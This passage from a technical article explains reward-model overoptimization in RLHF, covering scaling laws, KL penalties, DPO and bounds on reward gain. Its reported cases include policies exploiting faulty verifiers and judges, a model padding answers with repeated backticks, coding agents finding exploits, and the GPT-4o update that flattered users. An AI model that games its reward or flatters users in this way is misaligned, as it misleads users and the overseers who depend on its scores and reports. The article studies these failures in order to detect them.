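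Gao and colleagues then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the proxy and gold scores as KL grew. The gold model had no further influence on training.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score R well, with d standing for the square root of the KL from the initial policy:

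best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted numbers that differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. This β is not the KL coefficient. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors lower it. The length example has exactly the best-of-n form, with α about 1.41 and β 0.2.

The square root of KL is a natural scale because the formulas used earlier for inverted rewards give a gain of σ√(2·KL) when scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ. The proxy scores in the experiment eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, although Gao and colleagues could not find a formula that fitted them well.

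Gao and colleagues found formulas for the two gold curves by trial and error rather than deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right at the very start of training, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite.

### Where the gold score peaks

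The best-of-n curve has a slope of α − 2βd. This is zero at d = α/(2β), so the gold score peaks at a KL of α²/(4β²).

The reinforcement learning curve has a slope of α − β − β log d, which is zero at

d = exp(α/β − 1).

At the peak, the KL is d² = exp(2α/β − 2) and the gold score is βd. The table shows the results for made-up values of α = 0.3 and β = 0.1.

| KL in nats | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
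| 4 | 2.0 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 0.67 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 0.74 (peak) |
| 110 | 10.5 | 0.68 |
| 200 | 14.1 | 0.50 |
| 403 | 20.1 | 0 |

The peak is broad enough that a team wouldn't have to stop at exactly the right moment, since the gold score is within 10% of its maximum anywhere between 20 and 110 nats. But the position of the peak is very sensitive to the coefficients, because it depends exponentially on their ratio. Raising β from 0.10 to 0.12 moves the peak from 55 nats to 20.

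### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Larger proxies were less prone to overoptimization. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. By the formula above, a lower β means a higher peak at a larger KL.

More comparisons also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times barely lowered the loss on held-out pairs, from 0.686 to 0.684, while training once on 8,000 different ones lowered it to 0.655. (Guessing gives 0.693.)

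A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, so this is weak evidence that a more capable policy is no better at exploiting a reward model.

PPO used far more KL than best-of-n sampling, both to reach the peak gold score and to go past it. Best-of-n selects among responses the initial policy already writes, whereas PPO changes the policy repeatedly, and some changes add to KL without affecting either score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO reached a somewhat higher peak.

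### A KL penalty works like early stopping

Teams often add a KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. Gao and colleagues trained policies with several KL coefficients and found that the penalty did not change the gold score at a given KL. A stronger penalty made the run level off at a smaller KL. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between the two scores.

The formula for the best penalised policy suggests a reason. Lowering the KL coefficient moves that policy away from the reference along a single path, the family ρ·exp(λr). An idealised optimiser without a penalty follows the same path during training. The penalty then determines only where on the path the policy stops.

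Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. Lambert's chapter states the opposite, that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL, but offers no experiment to support this. The measured result seems more reliable, at least for PPO with a fixed reward model.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) also doubt that the KL penalty is a good defence. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they note that it slows training and may not improve the result. They got better results by penalising the size of the gradient instead, which steers the policy away from narrow peaks in the reward, where they expect it to be less accurate.

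A KL penalty can even preserve reward hacking that the starting model already does. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a penalty made reward hacking rarer. Raising the KL coefficient to 0.3 cancelled that improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because the penalty held the policy to the starting model's mix of honest and hacked answers. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that KL penalties and early stopping limit the total gain without distinguishing real improvement from gains made by exploiting errors.

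None of this makes the penalty useless. It can still keep text coherent and training stable, as earlier experiments showed.

### What the dashboard shows at the peak

The gold score's peak is not visible in the logged reward or KL curves. The reward curve plots the proxy score, which keeps growing roughly in proportion to d, the square root of KL. Without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows steadily and the reward curve stays close to a straight line. The gold-score curve fitted for reinforcement learning returns to zero at e times the value of d at the peak, whatever the coefficients. A run that peaked at step 1,000 would therefore be back at its starting quality by about step 2,700, while its proxy score would be higher than at any earlier step.

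Reading a few samples may not reveal where quality peaks. Gao and colleagues print the best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score rises throughout, while the gold score fluctuates and shows a smooth rise and fall only when averaged over many questions. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, so its scores are not a perfect measure of quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment measures the gap between a proxy and its labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people want.

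A similar divergence has appeared with reward models trained on real human preferences. Lambert describes an experiment in which Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic split a set of human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one of the reward models, and after about 150,000 training samples, the policy's gains on that model no longer carried over to the other.

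Quality can also fall quickly. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the model often exploited a faulty verifier even before training, and 56% of the responses that passed were wrong. Over 20 rounds of GRPO, with only 320 sampled responses per run, reward rose as the verifier's acceptance rate went from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct responses fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same thing happened with all five random seeds.

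### Direct preference methods

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) is the best-known method for training a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. It takes the formula for the policy that maximises the score minus the KL penalty, and solves it for the score. The result is the KL coefficient times log(π/ρ), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO puts this expression into the loss normally used to train a reward model and adjusts the policy directly, so that the preferred response in each pair gains probability relative to the other.

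In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of the KL coefficient. In place of the gold score, they used the models' win rates against human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-4.

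The win rate again rose and then fell as KL grew. Runs with a loose KL constraint typically peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model started to decline almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as Gao's formula. The data support a rise and fall but don't clearly favor either of these last two formulas.

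Under DPO, quality can fall even though there is no reward model for the policy to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a limited set of comparisons barely constrains the policy's behaviour on other responses. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, A, B and C, all equally likely under the reference policy. The data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The DPO loss is lowest when A and B are equally likely, but it doesn't depend on their combined probability. A policy that splits its probability evenly between A and B minimises the loss, and so does one that nearly always gives C, which nobody has rated, and splits the rest evenly between A and B.

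DPO has no reward curve like PPO's, so a team might instead watch the training loss or how often the policy ranks preference pairs correctly. For models of the same size, neither correlated much with the win rate.

### Newer experiments

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) repeated the gold-model design with newer models, training Qwen3 models to write stories. They used language models as judges, which read two stories and picked the better one, instead of a reward model that returns a number. They trained the policy with an online form of DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories for the judge to compare. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes, which rated policies on an Elo scale like the one used in chess.

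In one run, a policy with 4 billion parameters trained against a judge of the same size that reasoned before answering. The policy's gold rating rose to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. By then, a policy trained against an untrained version of the judge had overtaken it, with a rating of 542.

Policy size mattered more here than in the 2022 experiment. With the same kind of judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion one around step 320, while the two smallest peaked near the end of the run. Raychev and colleagues counted steps and Gao and colleagues measured KL, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Still, the earlier peaks in the larger policies are a reason not to assume that a larger policy can safely train for as long as a smaller one.

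Accuracy on a fixed test set was a poor guide to choosing a judge. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model more often on human-written stories than judges that answered directly. But the judges that answered directly produced policies with a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. Even among versions of the same judge, one with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. The advantage of judges that answered directly may partly reflect the gold model, which also answers without reasoning. When a different judge compared policies from two of the matched settings, it preferred the ones trained by those judges in only 42 of 80 cases.

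Ackermann and colleagues trained a small Qwen2.5 model on school-level math problems, with a larger one as judge. The judge had access to the correct answers, but the small model still learned to fool it, and true accuracy collapsed.

The KL at which quality starts to fall varies widely between experiments. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a 410-million-parameter policy with PPO, and its gold score collapsed only beyond about 200 nats. The best-of-n experiments by Gao and colleagues, by contrast, never went beyond about 10 nats. In the story experiment, Raychev and colleagues recorded a smoothed KL. Loosening the penalty raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122 and the recorded KL at the peak from 0.06 to 0.89. They decline to name a safe threshold.

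A single KL limit would therefore be wrong for most runs. Hugging Face's rule to stay below 10 nats would have stopped Wolf and colleagues' runs long before their gold scores levelled off, and in another set-up it could stop a run too late.

### When rising reward does track quality

An imperfect reward doesn't always make quality fall. *Optimizing the Score* cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) that found four ways true reward can change as selection gets stronger: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on which responses the reward model overrates and how often the policy gives them.

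With a strong judge, the reward and the gold rating can rise together for a whole run. When Raychev and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter policy against quick judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters, its gold rating peaked at steps 460 and 430 respectively, at or near the end of the record. Stopping early would have made these policies worse. In at least one case, though, a high rating hid a loss of variety. When the quick judge was the same size as the policy, 94% of the stories from the best checkpoint opened with the same line.

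Refreshing the reward model also helps. Bringing in new comparisons of the current policy's responses gives the reward model data on the kind of text it now has to score. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their fitted curve. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and each new reward model starts afresh with the same α and β, the total is

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The extra gain is βd log k. With the made-up coefficients from before, four rounds at a total d of 7.4 would raise the gold score from 0.74 to about 1.76. Each further round adds less. Refreshing the reward model also does not remove the independent error in the first example, because every new reward model has it too.

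Wolf and colleagues tested the idea over four rounds. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled new responses from the latest policy, and the researchers trained a new proxy on the comparisons. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, and the collapse beyond 200 nats disappeared. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

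Proxy reward models trained on comparisons from all rounds did much better than those trained only on the newest ones. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was also much safer than continuing with the latest policy. Policies that had already overoptimized rarely recovered, even with a better reward model, and those that were never restarted had average gold scores of zero or below in the third and fourth rounds. These models were very small by current standards, so the number of useful rounds may be different for larger ones.

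### Setting a KL budget

A team that can't refresh its reward model can still use a trial run to find a stopping point. It saves checkpoints from the run, asks people or an independent judge to rate them, and notes the KL at which quality was highest. It then stops later runs with the same method and reward model at about that KL. This is reasonable because Gao and colleagues found consistent trends in KL as long as the training method stayed the same, and because quality changes little near its peak.

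In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) argue that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons. They trained Qwen3 proxy reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The highest gold score grew roughly with the square root of that logarithm, which fitted the results far better than growth proportional to the number of comparisons or to its square root.

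By this rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles the useful KL budget, since the natural logarithm of the number of comparisons rises from 6.4 to 12.6. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule by selecting and reweighting responses from a fixed policy, without training one. The rule may therefore be a better guide to how the budget should grow with more comparisons than to its size in nats, especially for PPO, which uses much more KL for the same gain.

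A KL budget chosen for one reward model can be too large for a weaker one. In the worked example, the gold score peaked at 55 nats with β at 0.10 and at 20 nats with β at 0.12. A team that switched to the weaker reward model but kept its 55-nat budget would end with a gold score of 0.44, compared with 0.54 if it had stopped at 20 nats.

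## Does the ratio of reward to KL reveal more than either curve?

A KL budget limits how far a policy can move from the reference policy, regardless of how much the reward rises. Some teams therefore plot reward against KL, or divide one by the other, to see how much the score rises for a given amount of drift. This comparison shows how well the optimiser is working and can reveal a faulty measurement. It can't show whether the reward is right, because a good reward and a bad one can produce the same relation between score and KL.

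### Three ratios

A useful ratio starts from the *gain*, G, which is the policy's mean raw score minus the reference policy's mean raw score on the same prompts. Most reward models have an arbitrary zero point, so dividing the raw score itself by KL would be meaningless.

*Gain per nat* is G divided by KL, and *gain per root KL* is G divided by the square root of KL. *Marginal gain* is the extra score per extra nat, calculated as the change in G between two checkpoints divided by the change in KL.

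The three behave differently in a healthy run. If scores under the reference policy follow a standard normal distribution, the best policy at a given KL raises the mean score by √(2·KL), so a gain of g requires a KL of g²/2 nats.

| Gain | KL in nats | Gain per nat | Gain per root KL | Marginal gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.67 | 1.41 | 0.33 |

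In this example, reward gain per nat of KL falls by two thirds even though nothing has gone wrong, so anyone who plots this ratio should expect it to decline. Gain divided by the square root of KL is a better baseline because it stays at 1.41 throughout.

### The straight line in real runs

Bai and colleagues (2022) found roughly this pattern in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and plotted the reward model's score against the square root of KL. The curves were close to straight lines, especially with the 52-billion-parameter reward model. The lines were also roughly parallel across policy sizes, so Bai and colleagues suggest that a run with a small policy, which takes less compute, could predict how much a large one will gain.

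"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" explains the roughly straight-line relationship between reward score and the square root of KL by the small size of the policy changes. When a policy changes slightly, its score changes in proportion to the size of the change and its KL in proportion to the square, so the change in score is proportional to the square root of KL. The paper concludes that most of the training stays in this small-change region, and conjectures that within it the policy is only producing existing behaviours more often, not learning new skills. The straight line is weaker evidence for small changes than it seems, because normally distributed scores give the same line at any distance from the reference policy.

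Bai and colleagues also hoped that more predictable curves would help to reveal unexpected behaviour during training. But overoptimization does not always disturb the roughly linear relation between reward and the square root of KL. In the gold-model experiments by Gao and colleagues, the proxy score kept to this relation even as the gold score fell. Bai and colleagues trained some policies against smaller reward models and saw the damage when they scored the results with their largest one.

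### Why marginal gain equals β

As the KL coefficient β falls, the best policy moves away from the reference along the family π_λ ∝ ρ·exp(λr), where λ is 1/β. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) derives how fast the mean score and the KL grow along this path:

d(mean score)/dλ = V

d(KL)/dλ = λV

Here V is the variance of the scores under π_λ. Dividing the first line by the second gives

d(mean score)/d(KL) = 1/λ = β.

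This makes sense because the penalty subtracts β points from the reward for each nat of KL. If another nat raised the reward by more than β, the policy could increase its penalised reward by moving further, and if the last nat raised it by less, the policy could do so by moving back.

The variance is the only term that depends on the scores, and it cancels, so a reward for accurate answers and a reward for exclamation marks end at the same marginal gain. An inverted reward also ends there when the gain is measured in the score the optimiser receives.

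Marginal gain shows roughly how far optimisation has left to go. In an idealised run, it starts high and falls to β, the KL penalty coefficient. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001, and their KL was typically below 100 nats. If their scores had a standard deviation of 1 and their policies earned the highest possible reward at each KL, the marginal gain at 100 nats would still have been about 0.07, or 70 times β. The penalty would then have had almost no influence, as they suspected.

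When a controller holds KL at a target, KL barely changes between checkpoints, so the marginal gain in reward per unit of KL is hard to calculate. But if the run has converged, β should be close to that marginal gain, which is another reason to plot β.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive what determines the change in true quality when a policy reaches its optimum for a score r:

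change in quality = Cov(quality, exp(r/β)/Z).

The covariance is over the reference policy's responses, and Z is the constant that makes the weights average 1. For large β, this is close to the covariance of quality and score, divided by β. Quality therefore rises at first if better responses tend to score higher, and falls if they tend to score lower. Neither curve contains information about this covariance, so their ratio doesn't either.

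### How close a run comes to the best possible gain

The highest gain available at each KL forms a *frontier*. Ziegler and colleagues estimated this frontier for a small GPT-2 model. The score was a classifier's log odds that a text is a positive review. They sampled many continuations from the reference model and weighted each by exp(r/β), which approximates the best policy without training it.

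Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an exact formula for the frontier. For the best policy, the score r equals β log(π/ρ) plus a constant. Averaging this over the policy's responses, then over the reference's, and subtracting gives

G = β · [KL(π, ρ) + KL(ρ, π)].

This formula agrees exactly with the square-root rule when scores are normally distributed, although the paper presents it as a correction. For example, with β at 1/3, both divergences are 4.5 nats, and a third of their sum is 3, the gain in the table above. The new formula matters when scores have a different distribution.

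Monteiro Paes and colleagues then estimated the frontier for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and answering harmful prompts safely with a 7-billion-parameter one. They used 10,000 reference responses per prompt, though about 1,000 would have been enough in most cases. Best-of-n sampling came close to the frontier at every KL. PPO and GRPO stayed well below it, even after an extensive search for good settings.

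The paper attributes this to a structural limitation of current reinforcement learning methods. In the GPT-2 experiment, however, longer training closed most of the gap, which is a reason to doubt that explanation.

Reweighting n samples also can't extend the frontier past an estimated KL of log n, which is reached when all the weight is on one sample. With 10,000 samples the limit is 9.2 nats, which many PPO runs exceed.

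These comparisons also depend on the KL figure for best-of-n, and the standard formula gives only an upper bound on it. In the two-output example from Beirami and colleagues, if the better output scores 1 and the other 0, the best of 1,000 samples gains 0.5 points. The formula puts the KL at 5.9 nats, which implies a gain of 0.08 points per nat, but the true KL is 0.69 nats, so the actual gain is 0.72 points per nat. Monteiro Paes and colleagues avoided this error by using a better estimator from the Beirami paper.

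The ratio depends on the optimiser and can change while the reward stays the same. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems and plotted reward against sequence KL. A stronger penalty produced the same reward at a lower KL. Runs where the penalty's gradient averaged zero had the highest KL at a given reward, whatever the penalty coefficient β. A mistake in the KL code can therefore cause a low ratio.

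A higher ratio isn't necessarily better either. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but not the gold score.

### An upper bound for light-tailed scores

Very high scores are extremely rare in a *light-tailed* distribution such as the normal. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* proves that, if the reference policy's scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, then for any policy

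G ≤ σ√(2·KL).

For normal scores σ is the standard deviation, and for other distributions it can be larger. The proof starts from the divergence between an arbitrary policy π and the reweighted policy π_λ:

KL(π, π_λ) = KL(π, ρ) − λ·E_π[r] + K(λ),

where E_π[r] is the policy's mean score and K(λ) is the log of the average of exp(λr) over the reference's responses. The left side can't be negative, so λ·E_π[r] is at most KL(π, ρ) + K(λ). Light tails mean that K(λ) is at most λμ + λ²σ²/2, where μ is the reference's mean score. Subtracting λμ and dividing by λ leaves

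G ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2.

The right side is smallest when λ is √(2·KL)/σ, and its value there is σ√(2·KL).

This limit holds for every training algorithm, and for falls in the score as well as gains. With σ at 1, a policy 10 nats from the reference can gain at most 4.5 points. A gain of 6 needs at least 18 nats, so if the dashboard shows that gain at 10 nats, the measurements or the assumption about tails must be wrong.

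For a verifier that gives 0 or 1, σ is at most 0.5 and the bound becomes √(KL/2). By this bound, raising the pass rate from 30% to 100% requires a KL of at least 0.98 nats. The exact minimum is 1.20 nats, so the bound is fairly tight in this case.

The most ordinary cause of a breach of the bound is a dashboard that plots KL per token instead of per response. A KL of 20 nats over a 500-token response appears as 0.04 nats, for which the bound allows a gain of only 0.28. Top-k sampling or a forced minimum length can also make the KL estimate far too low.

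A change in the reward scale has the same effect. If a team retrains its reward model during a run and doesn't rescale the scores, a new version with twice the spread would double the gain. σ has to be measured on the same scale, ideally as the spread of scores among responses to the same prompt. The spread across all prompts is larger, because some prompts score higher than others, so using it makes the check less sensitive.

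If the scores have somewhat heavier tails, the limit is higher but still exists. For one class of such distributions, called sub-gamma, *Information Theoretic Guarantees* adds a term proportional to KL itself. Exceeding the original limit by a modest amount may therefore only mean that the scores are skewed.

The bound is a theorem, but using it as an alarm is an inference, and the paper doesn't report catching a fault this way. Passing the check is also weak reassurance, because the same limit applies to a correct reward, an inverted one, and one that the policy is exploiting.

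### When the score has heavy tails

A distribution of scores is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of very high scores falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, another policy can reach any mean score while its KL from the reference stays arbitrarily close to zero.

Suppose that the reward model mistakenly gives a score of 1,000 to one strange response, while ordinary responses average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The reference policy gives the strange response a log probability of −20, or one chance in 485 million. A policy that writes it 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, has a mean score of about 10. As in the earlier example of a rare response, this costs very little KL:

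0.01 · log(0.01/e⁻²⁰) + 0.99 · log 0.99 ≈ 0.14 nats.

With σ at 1, the light-tail bound would allow a gain of only about 0.5 at 0.14 nats. Checking the reference's scores beforehand would not have helped, because the strange response adds only about 0.002 to their variance and nobody would ever have sampled it.

The proof repeats this trick with rarer and rarer responses. Raising the probability of scoring above a threshold t to c/t raises the mean by roughly c or more. The resulting KL is about c/t times the log of how many times likelier those responses became. If one response in t³ scores above t, a gain of at least 10 requires about 0.15 nats at a threshold of 1,000 and about 0.0003 nats at a threshold of a million. If the scores were normally distributed, the same step at a threshold of 1,000 would require about 5,000 nats.

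Nearly all the policy's responses are unchanged in these examples, so their average true quality stays almost the same. Kwa and colleagues use the term *catastrophic Goodhart* for when a policy gets an enormous score with no more real quality than the reference model. A KL penalty can't prevent this, because the penalty is almost zero for such a policy.

By contrast, they prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the best policy's quality rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that quality has no upper limit. They acknowledge that real errors probably aren't independent of quality, which may be why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall anyway.

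The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not produce them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and KL would both grow large. They also point out that the problem can't arise when the reward is bounded, as with a verifier that only gives 0 or 1. But bounding the reward creates another problem when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. A trading agent with clipped rewards, for example, would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

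### Do real reward models have such tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, and a smaller model based on Pythia 1.4B scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Both sets of scores looked roughly normally distributed. The distribution of Starling's scores on random tokens was ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor stand-in for a language model's output.

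Samples of this size can't reveal a response with a probability of one in 485 million, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring text with a method for finding adversarial inputs. The best result scored only 2.24, and its log probability under Llama was about −1,340. Writing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL and raise the mean score by less than 0.03. Choosing the best of many ordinary responses would raise the mean score far more for the same KL.

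This evidence is reassuring but limited, because the search covered only one reward model and a tiny part of all possible text. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise reports that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompts. Its researchers had to add heavy tails to the training signal to study them.

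### Reading a change in the ratio

Small movements in marginal gain are mostly noise. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1, each checkpoint has 512 responses, and KL rises from 10 to 10.5 nats. On the best path the score should rise by 0.11, but the standard error of the difference is about 0.06. Whole runs are noisy too. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the KL coefficient to compare final scores at different KL values, and the scores did not rise steadily with KL, which the paper attributes to noise in training.

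A gradual decline in gain per nat is normal, and both the derivation and the straight lines found by Bai and colleagues support this. A decline in gain per root KL is harder to interpret. The score may be approaching a ceiling, as it must with a verifier, or the policy may be changing in ways that don't affect the score. Both explanations are inferences, and neither implies that quality is falling.

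If the ratio rises suddenly because the score jumps while KL hardly moves, the policy may have found a way to exploit the reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that a policy can, for example, adopt a flattering tone with very little effect on overall KL. But the same jump could come from the policy learning the required answer format, a new reward scale or a faulty KL estimate. All of these are mathematically possible, but that doesn't establish which is most common. Reading the highest-scoring responses from just after the jump is probably the quickest way to tell them apart.

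When the ratio is negative, the first thing to check is which of its two terms is negative. A KL estimate well below zero suggests the sampling faults that Hugging Face documents. If KL is positive and the score has fallen below its starting level, the cause may be a sign error, as the equations for inverted rewards predict, or a failing optimiser.

Marginal gain can also turn negative in a run that is working. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) plotted reward against KL during ordinary RLHF training and found a hook-shaped path, in which KL rose too far and then came back down as training converged. When the score rises while KL falls, the marginal gain is negative even though both changes are welcome. The paper warns that stopping training at a target KL could end such a run too early, during the overshoot.

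## What have the curves caught and missed in real training runs?

Few teams publish the curves from runs that went wrong. Most evidence about real faults comes from accounts written afterward, so readers often have to infer what the curves looked like. These accounts are usually more informative about how someone found the fault.

### A reward that would not rise

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a training run in which the reward curve revealed a problem but not its cause. The Chinese company MiniMax was training a large reasoning model, and the reward did not increase. To find out why, its engineers compared the probability that the text-generating program assigned to each sampled token with the probability that the training program assigned to it. The two should have been identical, but their correlation was only a little above 0.9.

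The engineers checked the network layer by layer and traced most of the error to unusually large values in the output head, the last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. After they switched that layer to 32-bit precision, the correlation rose above 0.99 and stayed there, and the reward started to grow.

A correlation above 0.9, which would be high in most settings, was low enough here to stop learning, probably because the update counted some of the numerical error as a change in the policy. The fault did not appear in MiniMax's smaller models with a more conventional design, so a trial run on one of those would have missed it.

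MiniMax published the token probabilities from before and after the fix but described the stalled reward only in words. The team used no KL penalty, so the reward was the only one of the two curves involved.

*Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) reports that mismatches of this kind can still destabilise training or make performance collapse, and traces some of them to where in a calculation each program rounds. Suppose an intermediate result is 10.03 and the next step subtracts 10. A program that keeps the intermediate result in 32-bit precision gets 0.03, but one that first rounds it to bfloat16, a 16-bit format with steps of 1/16 in that range, gets 0. Both programs are "16-bit" in that they round the final answer to bfloat16.

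MiniMax's engineers found a second fault that can stop a model from learning, in the settings of the AdamW optimiser. AdamW divides each weight's average gradient by its typical size plus a small constant, ε. Most of the model's gradients were smaller than 10⁻¹⁴, but the default ε in the training library was 10⁻⁸. For a gradient of 10⁻¹⁴, that default shrinks the step to about a millionth of its intended size, while MiniMax's replacement value of 10⁻¹⁵ keeps it at about 91%. If the weights hardly move, the reward and the KL should both stay nearly flat, although MiniMax doesn't show curves for this fault either.

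### Jumps in reward

A sudden rise in reward can be as informative as a stall. *StackLlama*, a 2023 tutorial by Hugging Face, describes how the team trained Meta's LLaMA model to answer questions from the Stack Exchange websites. The reward model learned from pairs of answers ranked by users' votes. *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, also by Hugging Face, gives the number of pairs as 100,000. In some runs the reward suddenly jumped, and when the team read the responses, they found mostly repetitions of the three backticks that mark a block of code. Answers with code do tend to rank higher on those sites, so the reward model had learned a real pattern, which the policy exploited by repeating the backticks.

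The team saw this only rarely and expected the KL penalty to counteract it in general. But repetition may add little KL, even though the text looks odd. MiniMax's engineers noticed that once a model starts repeating itself, the probability of each further token rises sharply, and they now cut off any response in which 3,000 consecutive tokens each have a probability above 0.99. If the reference model gives the repeated tokens equally high probabilities, each adds at most about 0.01 nats, so after the first few repetitions, another 100 tokens would add no more than about 1 nat.

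OpenAI reported in 2025 that a coding agent discovered two exploits that worked in nearly all of its training environments. Staff noticed both. Each appears as a large spike on a chart of exploits that a separate monitoring model detected, so the chart isn't evidence of what the reward curve looked like.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. OpenAI later published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

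The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In an early assessment, OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Two changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together, as in this made-up example. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, and two changes each shift the gap by 0.2 points towards the flattering answer. The frank answer still leads by 0.1 with either change alone, but the flattering answer leads by 0.1 with both. If the reference model gives the two answers equally often and the KL coefficient β is 0.05, the best policies compare as follows.

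| | One change added | Both changes added |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frank answers | 50% → 88% | 50% → 12% |
| KL from the reference | 0.33 nats | 0.33 nats |
| Rise in total reward | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Change in main reward | +0.11 | −0.11 |

KL and total reward are the same in both cases, so only a separate curve for the main reward would show which answer the policy had learned to prefer.

OpenAI published no reward or KL curves from the real run, so nobody outside the company can check whether they looked normal. Its account says that in later tests, offline evaluations generally looked good and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Neither set of tests measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI's A/B tests also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of their measures, so this test partly measured the same kind of signal that had trained the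 model.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which was not on the list of things to test for. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive test results and launched the model anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. People who talked to the model before launch had given the first warning, but the decisive evidence came from public use.

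### Reasoning that graders should not have seen

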